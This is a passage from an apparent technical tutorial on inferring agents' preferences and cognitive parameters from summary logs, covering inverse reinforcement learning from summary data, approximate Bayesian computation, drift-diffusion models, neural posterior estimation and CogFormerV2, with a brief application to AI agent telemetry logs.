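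The second menu is less decisive than the table suggests, because r and b can take any value, not just the three pairs shown. Suppose the two totals are 70 and 93, close to what the pair (1, 0.85) predicts. The pair (0.85, 1.6) predicts 61 and 94, and a conventional test at the 95% level would not reject it. Values of r as low as about 0.84 are compatible with both totals, whereas the first total alone allowed values down to about 0.77. The parameters are now identifiable, but the totals still constrain r only weakly. With 1,000 choices from each menu, the lower limit would rise to about 0.93.

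A better menu improves the estimate of r more than a moderately longer log does. If the second sure payment were 5 instead of 2, an agent with r = 1 would be indifferent and would gamble half the time whatever its precision, while any agent with r below 1 would lean towards the sure payment. Near this point of indifference, a small change in r visibly changes the choice rate. A result of 50 gambles in 100 would therefore put the lower limit for r at about 0.9, without adding any choices to the log.

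The log must also keep a separate total for each menu. If it stored only the combined number of gambles in the first two menus, the expected totals for the three agents would be 163, 167 and 170 out of 200, with random variation of about 5 either way. The same 200 choices would then barely distinguish the agents, and neither a smaller tolerance nor a better approximation to the likelihood would help.

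## A grid walker and a menu user known only by their completion times

The probability of the gambler's total had a simple formula because its choices were independent. A traveller's steps are not independent, because where she can go next depends on where she is now. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* (Kangasrääsiö and Kaski, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who can take several routes to work and prefers some kinds of scenery to others. The question is whether we can infer anything about her preferences from her journey times alone.

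Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Most methods need the agent's full path, meaning every state it passed through and every action it took. The full path is often unavailable because storing it costs more than storing a summary, sensors miss parts of it, opponents in a game hide their moves, or a data holder may release only totals to protect privacy. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski allow any summary of the path, as long as the analyst knows how the summary was made.

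The method models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each state, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The agent follows the best policy for its parameters θ, which can include reward weights or anything else in the model.

### A sum over every possible path

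Write ξ for a path and yᵢ for the summary of the i-th logged path. The likelihood of N summaries is:

P(y₁, …, y_N | θ) = Π_i Σ_ξ P(yᵢ | ξ) · P(ξ | θ)

P(ξ | θ) = P(s₀) · Π_t π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here π_θ is the best policy for θ. If the summary is a starting point and a number of steps, P(yᵢ | ξ) is 1 for every path with that start and length and 0 for all others. The inner sum therefore adds up the probabilities of all the paths that could have produced the log entry.

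On a square grid where a walker sometimes slips in a random direction, each step can end in up to four cells, so n steps allow up to 4ⁿ paths, or about 17 million for 12 steps and about a trillion for 20. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski's exact method lists the paths, and its running time rose steeply with the size of the grid.

When the summary is a step count, a program could avoid listing every path. The next cell depends only on the current one, so the program could track the probability of being in each cell after each step, combining all paths that reach the same cell in the same number of steps. This requires known transition probabilities and a summary as simple as a step count, but Kangasrääsiö and Kaski wanted a method for any summary.

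Kangasrääsiö and Kaski offer two approximations. The first, a Monte Carlo estimate, simulates many walks under the best policy for θ and averages P(yᵢ | ξ) over them. For step counts, this average is the share of simulated walks whose start and length match the observation. A 13 by 13 grid has 48 edge cells, so 1,000 walks from random edge cells give only about 21 per starting cell, and an unusual length may not appear at all. One zero estimate would make the product over all observations zero, so they add 1/N to each estimate, where N is the number of simulated walks. The second is approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), which uses the distance between simulated and real summaries, which they call the discrepancy.

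### Choosing the next value to try

Each new θ requires training a new policy, and rejection ABC would spend most of that training on values that fit badly. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski instead build on a method by Gutmann and Corander (2015), in *Bayesian Optimization for Likelihood-Free Inference of Simulator-Based Statistical Models*. The ABC version works as follows:

1. Choose a value of θ.
2. Train the agent until its policy is close to the best one for that θ.
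3. Simulate walks with this policy and reduce them to summaries.
4. Compute the discrepancy from the real log.
5. Fit a Gaussian process to all the pairs of θ and discrepancy so far, use it to choose the next θ, and return to step 2.

A Gaussian process is a regression model that gives a predicted discrepancy μ(θ) and a standard deviation s(θ) for every θ, including untried values. It assumes that similar parameter values have similar discrepancies, so the standard deviation is small near values already tried and grows with distance from them. Bayesian optimisation uses both numbers to choose the next value to try, commonly the θ that minimises μ(θ) − k·s(θ), where k sets how much the search favours unexplored regions.

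Suppose the process predicts a discrepancy of 1.0 ± 0.1 at θ = −0.3 and 1.4 ± 0.6 at θ = −0.8. With k = 1, the scores are 0.9 and 0.8, so the search tries −0.8, where the expected discrepancy is higher but the actual one could be much lower. If the new simulation leaves the prediction there at 1.4 ± 0.15, the score rises to 1.25 and the search moves back towards −0.3.

At the end, the analyst sets the tolerance ε to the lowest predicted discrepancy and estimates the likelihood as the probability of falling below it:

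L(θ) ≈ Φ((ε − μ(θ)) / s(θ))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε at 1.0, as in the example, the likelihood at −0.3 is 0.5, and the likelihood at −0.8 falls from 0.25 to 0.004 after the extra simulation. The analyst can evaluate this formula at as many values as she likes without further simulation.

In a model of bacterial infections in day-care centres, Gutmann and Corander used this search to get a likelihood curve from 50 simulations, where the standard approach took 15,000. But the search runs few simulations where the discrepancy is high, so the tails of the posterior are less accurate than its peak. Finding the region of low discrepancy also gets harder as parameters are added. The basic version assumes that the discrepancy is equally noisy everywhere, and *A review of Approximate Bayesian Computation methods via density estimation* (2019) warns that this assumption is often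 false and can distort the posterior. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski met a related problem in their exact and Monte Carlo versions. The likelihood was often unrealistically narrow when they used only the predicted mean of the Gaussian process, so they sampled whole surfaces from the process to include its uncertainty.

*Active Simulation-Based Inference for Scalable Car-Following Model Calibration* (2026) later extended the choice of what to simulate by selecting a traffic scenario along with the driver's parameters for each run, because the same driver behaves differently behind different cars.

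### The grid walker

The first experiments put Alice's problem on a grid. A walker starts in a random cell on the edge and earns a large reward for reaching the centre. Every step carries a penalty of 0.05, and one step in twenty lands in the wrong cell. Two or three kinds of terrain, which we can think of as swamp, forest and mountains, lie across the grid in random strips, and each has its own additional penalty between 0 and −1. The log contains only the starting cell and the number of steps. The analyst knows the map and has to infer the terrain penalties.

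The true penalties were −0.33 and −0.67 with two terrains, and −0.25, −0.5 and −0.75 with three. Each inference tried 200 values of θ with two terrains and 600 with three. To make the exact method feasible, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski compared the exact, Monte Carlo and ABC versions on grids of 9 by 9 and 11 by 11 and dropped walks longer than 12 steps, which removed 3% and 7% of the observations on average. They ran 30 repetitions and measured the error in the penalties and in predicted path lengths on new walks. The three versions did not differ significantly on either measure, and all beat a random guess. The two approximations also worked on larger grids, where the exact method was too slow.

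The lack of a significant difference over thirty repetitions suggests that the approximations add little error beyond the uncertainty that the log leaves, though it does not prove that the versions are equally accurate. A method that had learned nothing from the log would also have beaten a random guess, so that comparison is less informative than it looks. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski used the mean of the likelihood over the allowed range as their estimate. If a log contained no information, the likelihood would be flat and its mean would be −0.5 for both terrains. That estimate is off by 0.17, while a random guess is typically off by about 0.3. Accurate predictions do not show that the inferred parameters are correct either. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an older result that an agent's average path features can be enough to imitate it without determining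 its reward.

The likelihood maps are better evidence. In a representative example with two terrains, the ratio of the penalties was well identified, but their overall scale remained uncertain. We can see why if we ignore slips and discounting. The choice between two equally long routes then depends only on the ratio. For example, if one route crosses a single forest cell and the other crosses three swamp cells, their penalties total 0.67 and 0.99, and doubling or halving both terrain penalties doesn't change which route is better.

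The scale matters only when the walker weighs terrain against extra steps. With a swamp penalty of 0.33, she will take six extra steps (a total penalty of 0.30) to avoid one swamp cell, but not eight (0.40). Detours on a grid always add an even number of steps, so every swamp penalty between 0.30 and 0.40 leads to the same decision. Once the penalties are high enough that she avoids the terrain wherever she can, raising them further doesn't change her route.

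The likelihoods also varied in width between repetitions. Some were narrow enough to identify both penalties accurately, and others were too wide to identify either. The true penalties were the same every time, so the difference must come from the terrain and the particular walks. The recovery test therefore covered only one set of penalties for each number of terrains, and Kangasrääsiö and Kaski spaced those penalties evenly partly to make them easier to identify.

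### The menu user

The last experiment used human data. In a study by Gilles Bailly and others, 21 paid participants saw a word and had to click it as quickly as possible in a drop-down menu of eight items. Sometimes the word was not in the menu. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski used only the completion times from this study and whether the word was present.

The menu simulator adapts a 2015 model by Xiuli Chen and others, in which a simulated user learns where to look. Each look reveals how closely an item is related to the target and sometimes something about its neighbours. The user loses one point per millisecond, gains 10,000 for finding the target or correctly giving up, and loses 10,000 for giving up when the target is there. Three parameters were unknown: how long each fixation (a pause of the eyes on an item) lasts, how long it takes to select the target with the mouse, and the probability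 of recalling the whole menu after the first fixation. Inference involved training the simulated user for five million sessions on each of 1,000 combinations of these parameters.

The discrepancy compared the means and standard deviations of the completion times, separately for menus with and without the target. In an earlier analysis, pooling the two conditions had hidden a poor fit. Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, first fitted only the fixation duration to all the trials together. Their model's average time of 0.93 seconds nearly matched the observed 0.92, but when the target was absent, the simulated user took four to six times as long as people did. They then separated the two conditions and added the selection delay and the recall probability to the model.

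In Kangasrääsiö and Kaski's results, the posterior peaked at a fixation duration of 260 ms, a selection delay of 50 ms and a recall probability of 0.80. The fixation duration was correlated with each of the other two, because longer fixations lengthen the search while a shorter selection delay or better recall shortens it. The selection delay and the recall probability were not noticeably correlated. In the model, giving up takes no time, so the selection delay cannot make up for a change in recall when the target is absent.

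| | Model at the posterior's peak | People |
|---|---|---|
| Completion time, target absent | 430 ms | 470 ms |
| Completion time, target present | 980 ms | 970 ms |
| Saccades, target absent | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Saccades, target present | 3.1 | 2.2 |

The simulated user does not search as people do, judging by its saccades (the jumps of the eyes between fixations), which were not used in the fit. It makes more than twice as many saccades when the target is present as when it is absent, while people make only slightly more. With the target present, it spends about 320 ms per saccade, compared with about 440 ms for people. The model matches the total time by making too many saccades and spending too little time on each. The inference did not penalise this because the discrepancy included only times.

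The final model in the 2016 analysis had the opposite strengths. It made 2.0 and 2.2 fixations, very close to people's 1.9 and 2.2. It took 1,000 ms with the target present and 640 ms with the target absent, and the latter is much too long. Its selection delay was 290 ms, nearly six times Kangasrääsiö and Kaski's value. The two models differ in some details, but both take about a second to find a target, so completion time alone gives little reason to prefer either delay.

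*Parameter Inference for Computational Cognitive Models with Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Kangasrääsiö, Jokinen and colleagues, 2019) fitted the same three parameters with a slightly simpler model and data from ten of the participants. It compared four methods, giving each about 700 hours of processor time.

| Analysis | Fixation | Selection delay | Recall probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, ABC | 280 ms | 290 ms | 0.69 |
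| 2017, ABC | 260 ms | 50 ms | 0.80 |
| 2019, grid search | 260 ms | 150 ms | 0.61 |
| 2019, Nelder–Mead (a local search) | 220 ms | 290 ms | 0.51 |
| 2019, Bayesian optimisation, no prior | 150 ms | 430 ms | 0.22 |
| 2019, ABC | 220 ms | 290 ms | 0.58 |

Much of the spread follows the trade-off in the posterior, where the shortest fixations come with the longest selection delay and the poorest recall. As with the gambler, the prior then strongly influences the answer. Published studies put the average fixation at roughly 225 to 400 ms, and a prior based on such knowledge raised the estimate from 150 to 220 ms. The selection delay ranges from 50 to 430 ms in the table, so Kangasrääsiö and Kaski's conclusion that the parameters could be identified seems too strong for that parameter.

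The disagreement also arises partly because none of the four searches in 2019 had fully converged, and partly because training is random. In the 2016 analysis, three runs with the same parameters learned visibly different search patterns, probably because several strategies are almost equally good. In simulations, the parameters can be recovered fairly well. Moon, Oulasvirta and Lee (2023), in *Amortized Inference with User Simulations*, trained a neural network to infer the parameters of a similar menu model from four numbers describing a user's behaviour. According to their *Supplementary Material*, the recovered values explained 74–90% of the variance in the true fixation durations, 87–90% for selection delays and 77–82% for recall, but only 33% for the chance of taking in neighbouring items with peripheral vision. These results are for simulated users, and the saccades suggest that real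 people search differently.

The same trade-off makes it hard to interpret differences between individuals. The 2019 analysis also fitted the model to seven people separately. One had a very long selection delay and very short fixations, while two others had short delays and somewhat longer fixations. These differences may be real, but we would also expect them if the trade-off had shifted the estimates in opposite directions. Completion times alone might not distinguish these explanations, but eye-tracking could.

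### Logs that keep only costs and durations

Many logs of AI agents resemble the menu data. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, is developing conventions for calls to generative models. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specifies a separate record, called a span, for each call to a model. According to OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, the conventions also define two standard measurements, token usage and duration. Prompts and responses may contain personal data, so they are stored only if the developer opts in. An analyst may therefore know how many tokens a task used and how long it took, but not what the agent did.

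Kangasrääsiö and Kaski's approach applies to such logs if the analyst can simulate the agent, but very different agents may use the same total number of tokens. An agent that plans carefully might use 8,000 tokens in four calls of 2,000 each, and one that acts hastily might use 8,000 in sixteen calls of 500. The number of calls distinguishes them, so an analyst who wants to infer how far ahead an agent plans should keep the individual spans as well as the totals. She should also keep successes and failures apart, because the simulated average over both can match the observed one even when the simulated average for each is badly wrong, as happened for menus with and without the target.

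The simulator also has to reproduce how steps become log entries. A forty-second delay may come from long reasoning or a busy server, and if the simulator ignores the server, its delays will be attributed to the agent. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski suggest that when the relation between steps and log entries is unknown, analysts could estimate it from cases where the full path is available. For an AI agent, analysts could keep complete traces for a small share of runs. They could set some of those traces aside to check the simulated agent's steps, as saccades were used to check the simulated menu user's.

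## Response-time models and neural estimation

The menu user left nothing behind except times. Psychologists usually record a choice as well, and evidence accumulation models explain the two together. In these models, noisy evidence builds up inside the agent until it reaches a threshold, and the agent then responds. The best known is the drift-diffusion model of choices between two options, in which the evidence x changes over each brief moment dt by:

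dx = v · dt + dW

The drift rate v is the average speed at which evidence builds up in favour of one option, and dW is random noise. The evidence starts at a point w between two boundaries separated by a distance a, and the agent chooses the option whose boundary the evidence reaches first. The response time is the time the evidence takes to reach that boundary plus a non-decision time τ for seeing the question and pressing the button. Modellers fix the size of the noise at 1 because doubling the noise, the drift rate and the distance between the boundaries together would not change the choices or the response times.

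The model is closely related to the softmax rule. If the evidence starts midway between the boundaries, the probability of choosing the favoured option is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a · v))

When the drift rate is c times the difference in value between the options, this choice rule is softmax with a precision of a · c. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) uses the equivalence to reinterpret sensitivity to reward as proportional to caution. Choice precision therefore depends on both how much evidence an agent requires and how quickly it gathers that evidence. Separating the two requires response times as well as choices. An agent with a = 1 and v = 0.85 and another with a = 2 and v = 0.425 both choose the favoured option 70% of the time, but their average decision times are 0.24 and 0.94 seconds. A longer non-decision time could raise the first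 agent's average response time to match the second's, but it would delay every response equally, whereas wider boundaries also make response times more variable.

### Variants without a usable likelihood

For this simple version, a formula gives the probability density of any choice and time. The formula usually no longer applies once realistic features are added. For example, the boundaries may move closer together during a trial, so that a slow decision needs less evidence, or the drift rate may change. The likelihood is then an average over every noisy path that first reaches a boundary at the recorded time. Numerical methods can approximate this average for some variants, including collapsing boundaries, but a Markov chain has to compute it thousands of times. Fengler, Govindarajan and colleagues write in *Likelihood approximation networks (LANs) for fast inference of simulation models*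 (2021) that researchers therefore evaluate standard models for convenience, even when other models might be better.

These models became a main testing ground for neural methods because they are convenient to simulate. Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) note in *CogFormer* that the models are easy to program, often run in milliseconds and have few parameters. The simple version also has an exact likelihood, so researchers can check a new method's posterior against the correct one before trusting the method on a harder variant.

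### What would have to hold for an AI agent

Psychologists built these models for people and animals. The models would describe an AI agent only if the recorded duration measured deliberation and the agent collected evidence steadily until it had enough.

Clock time is a poor measure of response time for AI agents. *S1CogBench* (2026) timed 49,408 requests to decision models on a single processor and found that latency varied with the software's input handling and configuration. The number of reasoning tokens is a better candidate. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites a study in which it correlated with people's response times at 0.34 to 0.89 across seven kinds of reasoning task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) controlled for problem length, which affects both token counts and response times, and still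 found a clear correlation for GPT-OSS-120B.

Such correlations show that models and people find similar problems hard, but not that both accumulate evidence to a threshold. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), the correlations for five reasoning models were only 0.16 to 0.30, and the relation between an attempt's length and its success had opposite signs in models and people. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) tested models on mazes and concluded that the length of a reasoning trace depends on how far a problem lies from the training data rather than on how much computation it requires. Much of a trace also comes after the decision. According to *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), models wrote an average of 760 tokens after last changing their answer. An accumulation model would have to treat those tokens as non-decision time.

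Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, came closest to testing evidence accumulation. They showed seven language models a sequence of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. When the models answered directly, their answers depended far more on the last few letters than on the rest, and in most conditions they scored slightly worse on average than an uninformed guess. When they reasoned first, they weighted all the letters almost equally. But the length of their reasoning grew markedly with the number of letters and fell only weakly as the difference between the counts became clearer. An agent that stopped once it had enough evidence would shorten its reasoning much more on the clear cases. The models appear to have recounted the whole sequence. However, the instructions asked for a count, so the experiment provides little evidence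 about whether a model would stop early when free to do so.

A more direct test would separately vary a task's difficulty and an instruction to be careful. If the accumulation model fits, difficulty should change the fitted drift rate, and the instruction should change the distance between the boundaries. Without such evidence, an analyst should not interpret a boundary fitted to token counts as a measure of an agent's caution. The estimation methods work with any simulator, so they do not depend on whether the accumulation model fits.

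### Neural posterior estimation

Approximate Bayesian computation throws most simulations away and starts again for each new log. Neural posterior estimation (NPE) uses all the simulations to train a network, which then turns a log into a posterior:

1. Draw parameter values θ from the prior.
2. Simulate a log x with those values.
3. Repeat to build up a set of pairs (θ, x), usually at least a few thousand.
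4. Train a network that takes a log and outputs a distribution over parameters, q(θ | x).
5. Give the trained network the real log.

Training adjusts the network to minimise this loss:

L = E[−log q(θ | x)]

The expectation is the average over simulated pairs. The loss is low when the network assigns high probability density to the parameters that produced each log.

A case with only two kinds of agent, cautious and hasty, shows why minimising the loss yields the posterior. Suppose that 75 of every 100 simulations that produced a particular log came from cautious agents. Because the simulations drew agents from the prior, 75% is the posterior probability that the agent is cautious. The network receives only the log, so its output is the same for all 100. If it outputs 50%, its average loss is 0.69. If it outputs 95%, the average loss is 0.79, because each of the 25 hasty agents then adds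 a large loss. The average loss is lowest, at 0.56, when the output is exactly 75%.

The same holds for continuous parameters. For any given log, the average loss splits into two terms:

E[−log q(θ | x)] = H(p(θ | x)) + KL(p(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x))

H is the entropy of the true posterior, which the network cannot change. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's distribution is from the true posterior. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. A network that minimised the loss over unlimited simulations would therefore return the correct posterior for every log the simulator can produce, provided it could represent distributions of the right shape.

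The last condition matters because a network that can output only normal distributions will match the posterior's mean and variance even when the posterior has a different shape. For the ball that landed 13 metres away, it would put its peak between the low and high angles, where no angle would land the ball at that distance. Most analysts therefore use a normalising flow, a network that transforms a normal distribution into other shapes through a series of reversible steps. Flows can represent a posterior with several peaks or a curved ridge like the gambler's. Some early work on these methods came from neuroscience, where *Flexible statistical inference for mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (2017) proposed them for models of single neurons.

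### Neural likelihood and ratio estimation

Neural likelihood estimation (NLE) trains a network in the opposite direction, to predict behaviour from parameters:

L = E[−log q(x | θ)]

By the same argument, the loss is lowest when q(x | θ) matches the simulator's own distribution of behaviour, so the trained network approximates the missing likelihood. The network can learn from single trials. If the trials are independent given the parameters, the analyst can sum log q(x | θ) over them to approximate the log-likelihood of a whole log. She then adds the log prior and runs Markov chain Monte Carlo to draw from the posterior without further simulations.

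NLE developed from synthetic likelihood. *A Comprehensive Guide to Simulation-based Inference in Computational Biology* (2024) describes NLE as more flexible because it does not assume that the data are normal. NLE can also need far fewer simulations. Synthetic likelihood runs a new batch at every step of the Markov chain, whereas NLE trains a network on simulations from all the parameter values together, so it can interpolate between them. However, the network cannot be relied on outside the range it was trained on. *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference* (2021) claims a good approximation only where the prior assigns some probability.

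Ratio estimation replaces the density with a classifier. The classifier is trained on pairs of parameters and data, half genuine and half with the parameters shuffled, to estimate the probability d that a pair is genuine. For an ideal classifier, d / (1 − d) equals p(x | θ) / p(x), the factor by which Bayes' rule multiplies the prior. If d is 0.8, the data make those parameters four times as probable as before. Classifiers are often easier to train than density networks, but the analyst still has to run a sampler afterwards, and a classifier cannot generate new behaviour.

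### Choices and times in one likelihood

A drift-diffusion trial produces a discrete choice and a continuous time, and the usual normalising flows handle only continuous data. Boelts, Lueckmann and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible and efficient simulation-based inference for models of decision-making*, solved this by splitting the likelihood in two:

p(choice, time | θ) = p(choice | θ) · p(time | choice, θ)

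One network gives the probability of each choice, and a flow gives the density of the time for whichever choice the agent made.

Boelts and colleagues compared their method with the likelihood approximation networks of Fengler and colleagues. Those networks learn by regression from likelihood values, which the analyst must first estimate for each set of parameters. The published version used 1.5 million parameter sets with 100,000 simulated trials each, or 150 billion trials, while Boelts and colleagues used 100,000 trials in total. In 67 of 100 simulated logs, each with 100 trials from the simple model, the new method's posterior mean was closer to the exact one than the older networks' was. Simulation-based calibration also showed that the older networks systematically underestimated the distance between the boundaries and overestimated the non-decision time. A classifier, which would be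 right 50% of the time if the draws matched the exact posterior, could tell the new method's draws from exact ones about 65% of the time, against 70% for the older networks.

The new method recovered the true parameters as accurately as the exact likelihood did, so nearly all the remaining error came from the randomness of 100 trials. With 1,000 trials, the network's errors make up more of the total error because they add up over the log. If the network misjudges the difference in log-likelihood between two parameter values by 0.01 per trial, it distorts their relative probability by a factor of 2.7 over 100 trials and 22,000 over 1,000 trials. Boelts and colleagues found biases for some parameters at 1,000 trials and reduced them by combining the posteriors from five separately trained networks.

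They then added collapsing boundaries, where they had no exact posterior for comparison. The posteriors passed simulation-based calibration and predicted the simulated data well. Deistler and colleagues repeated the analysis with 200,000 training trials and recovered all five parameters of two simulated people.

### Which method suits which log

| | NPE | NLE | Ratio estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
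| New prior | Usually retrain | Rerun the sampler | Rerun the sampler |
| Longer log of independent trials | Train on logs up to that length | Add the new trials' log-likelihoods | Add the new trials' log-ratios |
| Choices and times together | Both are simply inputs | Needs a density for each type | Both are simply inputs |
| Time for a new log | Milliseconds | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to minutes |

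Training an NPE network builds in the prior, because the prior determines how often each parameter value appears in the training data. If an analyst later wants to use a similar prior, she can reweight the posterior draws by the ratio of the new prior to the old one. Reweighting helps little when she fits many agents together and estimates how their parameters are distributed across the group, because the prior for each agent then changes throughout the fit. A learned likelihood is much more practical in that case.

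The length of the log strongly affects how many trials an analyst must simulate for training. Covering 100,000 parameter sets and logs of up to 1,000 trials may take 100 million simulated trials for NPE, but only 100,000 for NLE. *GenSBI* (2026) lists this as an advantage of NLE, along with its ability to compare different models of the same data. NLE loses this simulation advantage when trials depend on one another, as they do for an agent that learns, unless the network also receives the relevant history.

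After training, NPE needs much less computation. Simulation-based calibration requires a posterior for every simulated log, and if one Markov chain takes five minutes, 400 of them take about 33 hours. A trained NPE network can produce the same number of posteriors in seconds. NPE is the natural choice for a thousand logs of similar length from the same kind of agent. NLE suits an analyst who has a few logs and expects to change the prior or add more trials.

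### Summary networks and sequential training

With NPE, the analyst can use a summary network instead of choosing summary statistics herself. Its output feeds into the network that produces the posterior, and she trains both on the same loss, so the summaries come to contain whatever helps predict the parameters. If the trials are independent, their order carries no information, so a simple design passes each trial through the same small network and averages the outputs. This gives the same result in any order and works for a log of any length. The number of trials must also be an input, because 1,000 trials justify a narrower posterior than 100 with the same average. More elaborate designs let each trial's output depend on the other trials before combining the outputs.

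A large network that learns summaries needs many simulations. It may also pick up features of the simulator that the real agent does not share. Deistler and colleagues point out that scientists have often picked summaries by hand for this reason, keeping only features they expect their model to reproduce.

All of this assumes amortised inference, in which one round of training works for every later log. An analyst with a single log and a slow simulator may prefer sequential training. She trains on simulations from the prior, gets a rough posterior for her log, simulates again from that posterior and retrains on all the simulations so far. As in sequential ABC, this concentrates the simulations on plausible parameter values. In NPE she must correct for drawing the later values from a distribution other than the prior. NLE needs no correction, because the distribution of behaviour at a given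 θ is the same however often θ appears in training. The trained network is accurate mainly for that one log, so a calibration check across the whole prior would mean repeating the rounds for each simulated log.

### Posteriors that are too narrow

With few simulations, a network can lower its training loss by concentrating on the parameter values it has seen, which makes its posteriors for new logs too narrow. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) argues that this is much worse than making them too wide, which wastes information, because a posterior that is too narrow can exclude the truth and lead a scientist to reject a correct theory. In *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026) replace the usual loss with the worst loss over a range of datasets close to the simulated ones. This brought the posteriors'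 coverage closer to the correct level on standard test problems with few simulations.

Running many simulations does not always prevent overconfidence. Deistler and colleagues trained five networks on three million simulations from a 31-parameter model of a small neural circuit in a crab. Each network was slightly overconfident, but the average of their five posteriors was well calibrated, because it is wider wherever the networks disagree. The marginal posterior for each parameter was almost as wide as the prior, but with the other 29 parameters fixed, the data tightly constrained the remaining pair. An analyst who looked only at these marginals would have wrongly concluded that the recording was uninformative.

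### One network for billions of models

Researchers usually fit several versions of a model, freeing one parameter, fixing another, or letting trial difficulty affect the drift rate. Each change normally requires new simulations and a new network. In *CogFormer*, Huang and colleagues trained a single network that also receives a description of the model. The larger second version, CogFormerV2, appeared in November 2026 in *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (Huang, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026).

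CogFormerV2 covers three families of accumulation model: drift-diffusion, racing diffusion and circular diffusion. In racing diffusion models, each option has its own accumulator, and the first to reach the threshold determines the choice. Circular diffusion models are for continuous answers, such as an angle on a dial. Within each family, the researcher chooses which parameters to estimate and which features of a trial may affect them. There are 14.6 billion possible configurations. Training took about a day on one graphics processor and used 192 million simulated datasets, so it covered at most 1.3% of the configurations.

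Huang and colleagues tested it on 1,000 random configurations, each with 200 simulated datasets of 500 trials. The normalised recovery error was 0.077. This is the typical distance between a posterior draw and the true value, divided by the range of true values. Drawing from a normal prior without using the data would give an error of about 0.26. The calibration error was 0.021, meaning the share of true values inside an interval typically differed from the stated share by about two percentage points.

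They also trained 15 networks for one configuration each and ran them on the same test data as CogFormerV2:

| | Recovery error, single-model networks | Recovery error, CogFormerV2 | Calibration error, single-model networks | Calibration error, CogFormerV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift-diffusion | 0.046 | 0.054 | 0.017 | 0.023 |
| Racing diffusion | 0.075 | 0.082 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| Circular diffusion | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.013 | 0.020 |

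The general network is slightly less accurate than the single-model networks in every family. For drift-diffusion configurations in which no feature of the trial affected the parameters, it matched them, and the gap appeared once such effects had to be estimated. Huang and colleagues calculate that training a separate network for every configuration would take 36.5 billion hours, assuming about two and a half hours per network. Nobody would want to train them all, but at that rate CogFormerV2 starts to save time after roughly ten configurations, which is a modest number for a research project. Anyone who downloads the trained network saves time from the first configuration.

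The true parameters were unknown for the data from three experiments with people, so only the predictions could be checked. The average error in response-time quantiles was 15 milliseconds for the racing model, 34 for the circular model and 110 for the drift-diffusion model. This last error is large enough to suggest that the drift-diffusion model, or the network's fit of it, missed something about how those people made their judgements.

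### An accumulator the network had not seen

Huang and colleagues then gave CogFormerV2 data from a fourth family, the linear ballistic accumulator. Its accumulators race as in the racing diffusion model, but each rises in a straight line, and only its starting point and speed are random. The network treated the data as if they came from the racing diffusion model. In the configuration the paper illustrates, the recovery error was 0.228, not much better than ignoring the data. Further training on 12.8 million simulations from all four families reduced the error to 0.171 and left accuracy on the original three unchanged.

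The paper's appendix reports lower errors across five configurations, with medians of 0.155 before the extra training and 0.103 after it, compared with 0.074 for single-model networks. The main text gives 0.134 after the extra training and 0.076 for single-model networks. By both sets of figures, the retrained network remained clearly worse than the single-model networks.

The original network's overconfidence was more troubling than its error. Its posteriors for the new family were much narrower than the prior, with a median contraction of 0.82, but their coverage was typically off by more than 23 percentage points. An analyst could not have told from the narrow posteriors alone that the data came from a different kind of agent. The extra training reduced the coverage error to about 2 points.

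The appendix also shows how a single-model network helps locate the source of an error. In one configuration, with four parameters and no effects of trial features, the retrained network and the single-model network both had an error of 0.149. The retrained network's extra generality did not increase its error there, and the data were most likely what limited accuracy. In another configuration, the retrained network had an error of 0.063 and the single-model network 0.026, so the retrained network failed to extract some of the information in the data.

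### A parameter that neither network recovered

The attentional drift-diffusion model describes an agent that looks back and forth between two options while deciding. Evidence for the option it is looking at counts in full, and evidence for the other is multiplied by a discount ω between 0 and 1. If the options supply evidence at rates A and B, the drift rate is A − ωB while the agent looks at the first and ωA − B while it looks at the second.

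For the attentional model, Huang and colleagues kept CogFormerV2's summary network unchanged and trained only a new output network. They compared this with a network trained from scratch. Neither reliably recovered ω, and the two recovered the other parameters about equally well. The failure of both suggests that the data contain too little information about ω. If only the first had failed, the likely cause would have been its summaries, which were learned from other models and might have discarded that information.

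The equations suggest why. If the agent spends equal time on each option, its average drift rate is:

(1 + ω) / 2 × (A − B)

A discount of 0.2 with a difference of 1.0 between the rates gives an average of 0.6, and so does a discount of 0.5 with a difference of 0.8. The difference was also unknown, so there was another ridge like the gambler's. The two cases differ in how sharply the drift rate changes when the agent looks away. The simulator generates these glances, but the paper lists only the choices, the response times and the description of the model as inputs to the networks. Without the glances, the changes in drift rate look much like extra noise.

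The comparison is not conclusive, because the two networks had similar designs and the same training budget, and so could share a weakness. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that no general method distinguishes missing information from a network that fails to use it. For two particular parameter settings, though, an analyst can check without a network. She can simulate a very large number of trials with a discount of 0.2 and a difference of 1.0, do the same with 0.5 and 0.8, and compare the distributions of choices and times. If the distributions are practically identical, no estimator could use such a log to tell those two agents apart. If they differ, how much they differ indicates how many trials she would need. She could also add the glances to the inputs and retrain the network. If it then recovered ω, the log would have to record where the agent looked as well as what it chose and when.

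## Learners and planners whose internal states are not logged

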